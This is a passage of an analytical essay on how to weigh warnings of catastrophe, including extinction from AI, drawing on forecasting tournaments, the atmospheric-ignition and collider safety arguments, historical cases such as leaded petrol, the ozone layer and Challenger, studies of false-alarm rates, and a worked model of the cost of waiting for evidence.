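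A sceptic might instead point out that none of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander replies that a more intelligent human species has replaced an earlier one about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. The comparison is weak, because some of those species coexisted for a very long time and none designed its successor. But he uses it only to show how easily people can answer one reference class with another, which he calls "reference class tennis".

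Alexander put his own estimate at 33%. He also claimed that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but this cannot be right in general. If someone knows only that a ball is red, blue or green, giving each colour a 50% chance adds up to 150%. Complete ignorance therefore supports 50% no more than it supports zero.

Cowen also made a more careful point that Alexander largely does not address. People can more easily describe how things might be destroyed than how they might hold together, so those who keep discussing the future will tend to talk themselves into pessimism. If so, the number of published disaster stories is poor evidence of danger. The stories may still be true, but this is a reason to count the independent premises behind them instead of the stories themselves.

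### What disagreeing forecasters learned from each other

To find out why informed people disagree so much, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for 169 experts and superforecasters. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction by AI alone, the figures were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The participants had months to argue and could win money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

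The two groups' forecasting records give no reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions, whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. Narayanan and Kapoor also have doubts about using track records at all.

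*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a later study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Averaged over its possible answers, the best question they found would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20, though a surprising answer could move people further. This suggests that the two sides can agree on all the evidence they expect to see this decade and still disagree about the chance of such a catastrophe.

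The two groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. For the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would severely harm humanity, and the sceptics gave 30%. This question included some harms short of extinction, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that many of the sceptics thought the danger was far off rather than absurd.

More recent results show some agreement about how important AI will be, though this does not imply agreement about whether it could kill everyone. In 2025 and again in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the difference between them. A majority of each group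 also expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

### Whether the first bomb would burn the air

Scientists have twice had to decide, before running an experiment, whether it might destroy the world. In 1942, while physicists were planning the first atomic bomb, one of them, Edward Teller, suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The fusion would release more heat, which would make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Nobody could test this safely, because a full test would have meant setting off the bomb.

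Teller's worry was almost entirely speculative. Nobody had observed such a fire, and his worry depended on several premises about conditions that nobody had created. His colleagues still took it seriously and did the calculation. Hans Bethe soon concluded that ignition was practically impossible, because the hot gas would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that they would have abandoned the bomb if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. Bethe denied that anyone had calculated such a probability.

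Before the test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a fuller account of the calculation in a paper dated 1946. They found that energy losses would always exceed the gains, but thought that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made "further work on the subject highly desirable".

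They were right about the atmosphere, but physicists at the same laboratory badly miscalculated the yield of a later bomb. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which was expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons and yielded 15. The designers were leading experts who knew that the stakes were high, but they overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb, and this single error made their estimate far too low. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

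### Whether colliders could destroy the earth

The second case arose when physicists built machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York, and later the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. Others feared that the collisions might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, or might cause empty space to collapse into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light.

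This time physicists had observations to draw on. Cosmic rays have been striking the earth, the moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them, often with more energy than any collider can produce. A 1999 analysis used this kind of reasoning to put the risk from strange matter at less than 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

The analysis needed about 30 steps. As Ord and colleagues point out, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake, which is more than a million times larger than the risk the analysis reported. The reasoning did have a gap, which nobody noticed until 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom realised that the earth's survival is not enough to show that such disasters are rare, because even if they were common, anyone left to ask the question would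 be living on a planet that happened to survive. After correcting for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year.

The safety case for the LHC was stronger because it had three arguments, all of which would have to fail before there was any danger. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any tiny black hole the collider made would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stuck in the earth long ago, and the earth has survived. If that was wrong too, either they would take longer to consume the earth than it will naturally last, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

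### When the argument itself may be wrong

From these cases Ord and colleagues draw a general lesson. Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is flawed, the second part of the sum is one in a million. The total risk must be at least that high, even if disaster is impossible according to the report. In this example, the total risk is about 1,000 times the report's figure.

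A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Physics may be more reliable, but many flawed papers are never retracted. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at Oxford of collider risks below 10<sup>−40</sup>. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure by itself.

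Extra uncertainty could lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. For the same reason, uncertainty lowers forecasts that are close to 100%. If someone argues that superintelligence would be 99% likely to kill everyone, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and the risk of extinction would be 5% if it is, the overall risk is about 80%.

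The hardest figure to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody really knows it for the LHC. It is close to a prior probability, because it describes how likely disaster would be without that argument. A flaw in the argument does not in itself suggest danger. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument about RHIC, their limit on the risk was lower than the original. A physicist who thinks colliders would almost certainly be harmless even if the argument failed can put the chance of disaster in that case at one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, and the extra risk from a possible flaw then nearly vanishes.

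Ord and colleagues reply that, with so much at stake, such a low figure needs its own argument. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it were flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought the existing report should not settle the matter, and recommended independent checks and a "red team" that would try to show that the danger was real. A second argument helps a great deal if it is truly independent, because if each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in a million.

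Narayanan and Kapoor draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same observation. They agree that a forecaster should allow for the chance that a model is wrong, but point out that no model can supply that probability, so the final number must be partly a guess. They are right, and this applies to reports about colliders as much as to forecasts about AI. People still had to decide whether to turn the colliders on, even though the risk estimates were partly guesses.

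No argument for the safety of AI is good enough to check in this way. The bomb physicists could compare the energy that fusion would release with the energy that radiation would carry away, and the collider physicists could point to the moon's survival. AI researchers have no accepted theory that predicts what goals a superintelligence would have, and no comparable natural events to examine. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million is therefore claiming more than the collider physicists could support with a single argument, and with much less support.

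## How often dismissed warnings were right

Nobody can yet check the arguments about AI by calculation, so both sides often appeal to history. People who warn of a catastrophe cite leaded petrol and the ozone layer, where companies dismissed warnings that turned out to be true. Sceptics cite scares that came to nothing. Examples of both are easy to find, but they don't show how often such warnings are right.

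### Leaded petrol

In 1921, chemists at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped petrol engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. The Surgeon General, who ran the service, asked whether the makers had considered this. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist behind the additive, replied that they had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, count this among many cases in which a company treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that there was no harm.

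By late 1924 at least eleven workers had died at the plants that made tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, so everyone agreed that it was deadly in concentrated form. In May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on whether leaded gasoline also endangered the public.

Robert Kehoe, a doctor whom the industry had hired the year before, promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed "an actual hazard", but he opposed giving up such a valuable product "on the basis of opinion". A New York hospital director wanted the fuel kept off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. Nriagu (1998) argues in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that Kehoe's demand for proof of harm delayed controls for nearly four decades.

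The critics included leading experts on industrial poisons, but they had hardly any measurements of the public's exposure. Most of the data came from the companies or from a government study that General Motors had paid for. A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer use might slowly poison some people and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and for the next 40 years the industry paid for all the research on the additive. Kehoe's demand for facts would have been fairer if independent researchers had been collecting them.

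The companies also had an alternative. In 1921 Midgley drove a car running on petrol with 30% alcohol to an engineers' meeting, and praised alcohol for burning cleanly without knocking, though it was expensive. By 1925 he and his superior were telling the public that scientists knew of no substitute for lead.

Kehoe's reassurances relied on comparison groups that had themselves absorbed lead pollution. He found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and later in Mexican farmers who lived far from any industry, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and therefore harmless. The geochemist Clair Patterson discovered the mistake while measuring lead in minerals to work out the age of the earth. Lead from his surroundings kept contaminating his samples, so he learned to keep it out, and then used the same precautions to measure lead in Greenland ice and the deep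 ocean. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times as much lead as they would have without industry.

The journal had asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper, and he recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. After Patterson refused research money from the company that sold the additive, the Public Health Service did not renew its contract with him, and the American Petroleum Institute cancelled its own.

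Car makers had a different reason to give up lead. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit its new cars with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. In 1973 the EPA ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol to protect health. The lead industry sued and lost on appeal in 1976, when the court held that regulation under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". Over the next four years the amount of lead in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

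By then Americans had burned more than six million tons of lead in petrol. In 1979 Herbert Needleman found that children with more lead in their milk teeth had IQs about five points lower. The industry dismissed this as a small effect. But if everyone's IQ fell by five points, the share of people with an IQ below 70 would rise from about 2.3% to 4.8%, and the share above 130 would fall from 2.3% to 1%. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

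### The ozone layer

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that nothing near the ground breaks them down. Molina and Rowland calculated that the gases would drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Other scientists had already found CFCs in the air far from any source, but nobody had observed a loss of ozone.

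DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Kehoe had made a very similar promise about lead. The American government did not wait for that evidence. In 1978 it banned CFCs from most spray cans, where cheap alternatives existed. Manufacturers kept using CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam.

The case for going further then seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%. A year later, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. American satellites had recorded the same loss, but the software had flagged such low readings as possible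 errors. Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but they had not predicted the Antarctic hole, which depends on reactions on icy clouds that form there in winter.

In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet confirmed that chlorine was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and governments later strengthened the treaty to phase them out completely.

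The main response therefore took 13 years. Nobody knows exactly how much harm the delay did. But common CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years, and scientists do not expect the Antarctic ozone to recover until about 2066. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that acting from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

The ozone warning is probably the best precedent for people who warn about AI, because Molina and Rowland started from an argument and governments acted partly on it. But scientists could check parts of that argument separately, by testing the reactions in a laboratory and sending up balloons to look for chlorine.

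### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets because the cold had stiffened them. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned his managers six months earlier that the seals could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order".

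The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Boisjoly and his colleagues persuaded Thiokol to recommend a delay. Price quotes the reply of Lawrence Mulloy, a shuttle manager at NASA: "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Boisjoly later told the presidential commission investigating the disaster that the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe. In a normal review, contractors had to show that launching was safe.

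The engineers lacked proof, but the records contained better evidence than anyone presented. That evening people looked only at the flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear link with temperature because one had taken place on a warm day. The commission later added the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. The temperature at the launch was 36°F (2°C).

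NASA's managers told the commission investigating the loss of *Challenger* that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle on each flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, found that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights was about 22% by the engineers' estimate and about 0.025% by the managers' figure. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

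Waiting for warmer weather might have delayed the Challenger launch by a few days, whereas the disaster grounded the shuttles for more than two and a half years. This is one of the clearest historical cases for lowering the standard of proof for a warning. It is a weaker guide to AI policy, because halting AI development would mean giving up far more than a short delay to one flight.

### Asbestos and tobacco

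British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain first regulated the dust in 1931 and banned the last common form of asbestos in 1999. More than 2,000 people in Britain still die each year of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Large studies in Britain and America linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but American cigarette packets carried no health warning until 1966. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century.

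Companies in both industries demanded more proof, much as Kehoe had. But doctors could already count sick patients, so we can learn more from these cases about ignoring evidence of harm than about how to treat a warning before any harm has occurred.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. According to Hansen and Tickner in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, health officials took it so seriously because new strains usually appeared at the end of one flu season and returned as an epidemic in the next, and every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic.

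In March, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he said later. The threshold formula suggests that he had a reasonable case. The 1957 flu pandemic had caused losses of about $7 billion. If side effects are ignored, a vaccination program that could prevent half of such a loss was worth $135 million as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 4%.

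The pandemic never came. By December about 40 million people had received the vaccine, and doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was at least five times as common among the vaccinated, so the government suspended the programme. The government had spent more than $100 million on the programme, and injury lawsuits probably cost it about as much again.

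Ford's advisers put the burden of proof on doubters and gave them little chance to meet it. One member of the vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but the committee never properly discussed this. British researchers later gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms, but the government went ahead anyway. Buying the vaccine is therefore easier to defend than injecting people with it before anyone had found a second outbreak.

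A false alarm can also make the next real warning harder to act on. Mazur, a sociologist who studied old health scares, lists regulators' lost credibility among the harms, along with wasted money and needless fear.

### Recombinant DNA and the year 2000

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and insert them into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to stop the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The American government issued formal guidelines the following year.

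Researchers then tested the fear by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria. The DNA almost never infected mice this way, and it was far less dangerous in the bacteria than in the virus itself. The government relaxed its guidelines from 1978, and by 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria. The disasters that Berg and his colleagues feared have not happened in the half-century since their warning.

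This was probably a false alarm, but it did little harm, because most of the experiments stopped for less than a year. The scientists who raised the alarm also carried the burden of proof and helped to settle the question, which would be harder to arrange among companies racing to sell a product.

The year-2000 computer fault is harder to classify. Programmers had saved memory by storing only the last two digits of each year, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Some people predicted that power grids and banks would fail. Gartner, a research firm, estimated the worldwide cost of repairs at $300 billion to $600 billion. Little went wrong when the date arrived.

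The year 2000 bug was real, and many systems needed repair. Some of the faults that programmers missed were serious. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But the predictions of collapse were wrong by the end of 1999, when most of the important repairs were complete. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia spent much less and had few problems, though those countries relied less on computers and benefited when foreign software companies fixed their products. Nobody can say how much of the money was wasted without knowing what would have happened if people had spent less.

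### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In a study that the European Environment Agency published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how common false alarms are. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm or overregulation. They then checked each case against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted against the supposed danger and later evidence had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the danger was not real.

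| How Hansen and Tickner classified the case | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had ignored another danger of the same thing | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the danger would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
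| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three genuine false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 because officials expected disease to ruin the harvest.

The 88 cases came mostly from a few books and lists by people who thought society worried too much. If even those collections contain seven times as many real dangers as genuine false alarms, their compilers were careless about what they called a scare, including acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer.

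Hansen and Tickner's study cannot show that only four in 88 warnings are wrong. The claims that MMR causes autism and that coffee causes pancreatic cancer were also mistaken, and the study excluded them from the four only because no government had acted on them. If all 11 unregulated cases were false alarms, the share of false alarms among settled cases would rise from 4 in 32 to 15 in 43, or about a third. That is an upper limit, because one of the 11, a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield, did injure many women.

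False alarms are also hard to establish, because anyone who says that a danger was imaginary has to show it with high confidence, and disputed cases are not counted. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. The evidence has since changed on some of the cases they left open, including mobile phones. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

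Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could do so. Their conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" still goes too far. They showed that governments seldom regulate a danger that scientists later agree was imaginary. That might be because warnings are usually right, or because governments seldom act on weak warnings.

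### Lists that leave out half the cases

Suppose people issue 200 warnings, of which 60 prove right and 140 wrong. A campaigner could publish an accurate list of 20 that were right, and a company an accurate list of 20 that were wrong, but neither list would show that 30% of the warnings were right.

Real lists of warnings often include only one kind of case. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, one of the main sources of the 88 cases, contains only alleged false alarms. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, contains only missed warnings. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. Lead, ozone and *Challenger* are also a selected list, because people remember them for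 warnings that were right.

A fairer sample would include warnings that somebody wrote down before knowing whether they were right. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a Resources review of Mazur's book, describes a sample close to this. Mazur took 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had listed in 1977, and judged them with decades of hindsight. He found 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not.

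Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to how likely it was to be true. This suggests that the source of a warning helps in judging whether it is true, as Price argued, but that an alarming headline is not evidence for or against the danger.

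A rate of 18 in 31, or 58%, is high enough to justify many cheap precautions. But all 31 warnings had become public controversies, so the sample leaves out obscure ones. It also mixes warnings that governments heeded with ones they dismissed. Measuring how often dismissed warnings were right would require recording every serious warning as it appeared, noting how the authorities responded, and waiting to see which proved correct. Until someone does that, nobody can say whether the companies that dismissed warnings about lead and CFCs were typical.

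### People have always predicted doom

A related argument against AI warnings is that people feared earlier technologies and were wrong. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo said in 2024 that people had at some point considered everything "from trains to electricity" to be the end of the world. Some Victorian doctors thought the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, but there is little sign that experts expected trains or electricity to end the world.

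In 2024, Alexander examined the argument that warnings about AI can be dismissed because past warnings, such as those about coffee, were wrong. The coffee panics show that warnings can be wrong, which nobody disputed. To show that warnings are usually wrong, the argument would also have to count the ones that came true, and Alexander names the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as disasters that some people had predicted. One weakness in his reply is that few people predicted these disasters long in advance, which is what people who warn about AI are trying to do. But he is right that anyone who infers a general rule from coffee has to explain why AI is more like coffee than like a disaster that happened.

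In *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo restricts the comparison to predicted disasters that many relevant experts took seriously. He lists four: mass starvation from overpopulation, the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war. He counts the first as false and the others as real dangers that people at least partly averted. The restriction is sensible, because prophecies based on scripture are weak evidence about warnings from chemists. But Petillo admits that he compiled the list from memory, and four cases are too few to give a rate. The starvation prediction was badly wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and famines killed far fewer.

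Anyone who gives a warning can also avoid being proved wrong by calling a disaster that didn't happen "averted". Someone who claims that a precaution prevented a disaster should be able to say what it changed. This is possible for ozone, because scientists measured the chlorine in the air rising until the treaty took effect and then falling. The evidence that precautions prevented nuclear war is much weaker.

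### Why survivors never observe an extinction

No prediction of human extinction has ever come true, but if one had, nobody would be alive to record it. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations each receive ten warnings of extinction, and that each warning has a 10% chance of coming true. About 349 civilisations survive all ten. Historians in each of these can truthfully say that all ten warnings were false alarms, just as they could if the warnings had been baseless and all 1,000 civilisations had survived.

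People disagree about whether surviving past warnings is evidence that the danger was small. If they treat their survival like any other observation, getting through ten such warnings is evidence against the danger, because they had only about a 35% chance of doing so if each warning carried a 10% risk. Their survival would then cut the odds that the warnings were that dangerous by a factor of nearly three. If people should instead start from the fact that somebody is there to ask, survival was certain whether or not the danger was high, so it is not evidence either way. Tegmark and Bostrom reasoned in the second way about colliders.

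A clean record gives no positive reason to expect extinction on either view. It is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, so people have to rely more on other evidence. One source is smaller disasters, such as smaller asteroid impacts, which leave survivors who can count them.

### AI's own record

The best-known alleged false alarm about AI, which Casado cited, concerned the language model GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full version to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August. In November, nine months after the announcement, it released the full model and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI had presented the staged release as an experiment, not as a prediction of disaster. The episode resembles the pause in recombinant DNA research more than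 the swine flu vaccination.

Two days after Coxon resigned, Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, used a failed forecast by Hinton against the warnings. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists. This is a fair reason to trust Hinton's dates less, but he was wrong about how soon AI would replace a profession, not about whether very capable AI would be safe.

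AI researchers have often expected too much too soon. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, who said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The archive leaves out predictions that came true. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes them, and by September 2026 it had found only one in five settled forecasts correct. But it covers only the "loudest public predictions", which are likely to be extreme.

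Recent forecasts from wider groups have mostly erred in the other direction, by underestimating AI's progress. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people's forecasts, but AI had already reached 94% by September.

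The largest forecasting error was about unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. It seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had expected progress like this, and Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

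Todd also reports that most people correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and his own forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high. The misses are not independent, since many forecasters made the same mistake of doubting that a recent acceleration would last.

These results undermine the general complaint that people who warn about AI exaggerate how fast it is improving. They are much weaker evidence about danger, because a forecaster could expect AI's advances in mathematics decades too late and still be right that it will remain under control. It is too early to judge the warnings of extinction. In 2023 Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast false before 2043.

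## Whether evidence will arrive in time

Governments have to decide what to do before 2043, when they could see whether Hinton was right. They can adopt a safeguard now, or wait and adopt it only if the danger proves real. Waiting is often sensible, because most people don't want to pay for protection against a danger that doesn't exist. But waiting goes badly wrong if the disaster itself is the first clear evidence.

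### What waiting costs

Suppose a danger has a 2% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 1,000. A safeguard costs 10 and prevents the whole loss if people adopt it in time. Let q be the chance that, if the danger is real, evidence of it will appear early enough for people to adopt the safeguard in time.

Acting now costs 10 whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing in the 98% of cases where there is no danger. In the other 2%, it costs 10 if the warning comes in time and 1,000 if it does not. The expected loss from waiting is therefore

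0.02 × [10q + 1,000(1 − q)] = 20 − 19.8q.

The expected loss from waiting is lower than 10, the loss from adopting the safeguard now, only if q, the chance of a timely warning if the danger is real, is above about 51%. The error-cost threshold for this safeguard is about 1%, so a 2% danger justifies adopting it rather than never acting. But someone who accepts that can still reasonably wait if they think a timely warning is more likely than not.

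The answer moves a long way when the figures change.

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 51% |
| The danger is 10% likely | 91% |
| The safeguard costs 1 | 95% |
| The safeguard costs 15 | 25% |
| The safeguard costs 20 | 0% |
| The safeguard removes 80% of the loss | 38% |
| The safeguard removes half of the loss | 0% |
| The safeguard works fully now, but removes only half of the loss after a warning | No value of q is high enough |

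Waiting is more attractive when the safeguard is expensive or only partly effective, and hard to defend when it is cheap. People most often overlook the last row, where a late safeguard works half as well. The expected loss from waiting is then at least 0.02 × (10 + 500), or 10.2, even when a warning is certain to come.

For q to be high, a sign must be visible, somebody must recognise it, and people must then act on it before it is too late. If each of these three steps has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, q is about 51%, and waiting and acting are almost equally good choices. The third step failed before the *Challenger* disaster, when managers went ahead with the launch even though engineers had seen the damaged seals and recognised the problem.

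Advice to wait for the evidence depends on a claim about q, even though it can sound like a refusal to make any claim. Anyone who gives this advice owes a reason for believing that claim, just as anyone who wants to act at once owes a reason for thinking that the warning will come too late.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues against waiting until someone can calculate the risk from AI. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetically modified crops when they could only estimate the dangers. Tokson, a law professor, thinks that whenever a new technology carries a real chance of catastrophe, they should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a precise probability first, but it leaves out whether evidence will arrive in time. Two equally uncertain dangers can give very different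 amounts of notice. Volcanoes usually rumble for days or weeks before a large eruption, so a town can often wait for signs before it evacuates, but a new virus may be in several countries before any doctor has identified it.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a general reason why warnings come late. People can easily change a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know what needs changing. By the time they find out, they have built factories, jobs and habits around it, and change has become slow and expensive. Leaded petrol followed this course. Few engines depended on it when the Surgeon General called his conference in 1925, but by the 1960s car makers had been designing engines around it for decades.

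Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they could still correct easily after finding a mistake, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. On that advice, a company should be slower to release a model for anyone to download than to offer it through its own website, because it cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. He writes that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He finds current models far more informative, and believes that an extra year or two of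 study could greatly reduce the risk.

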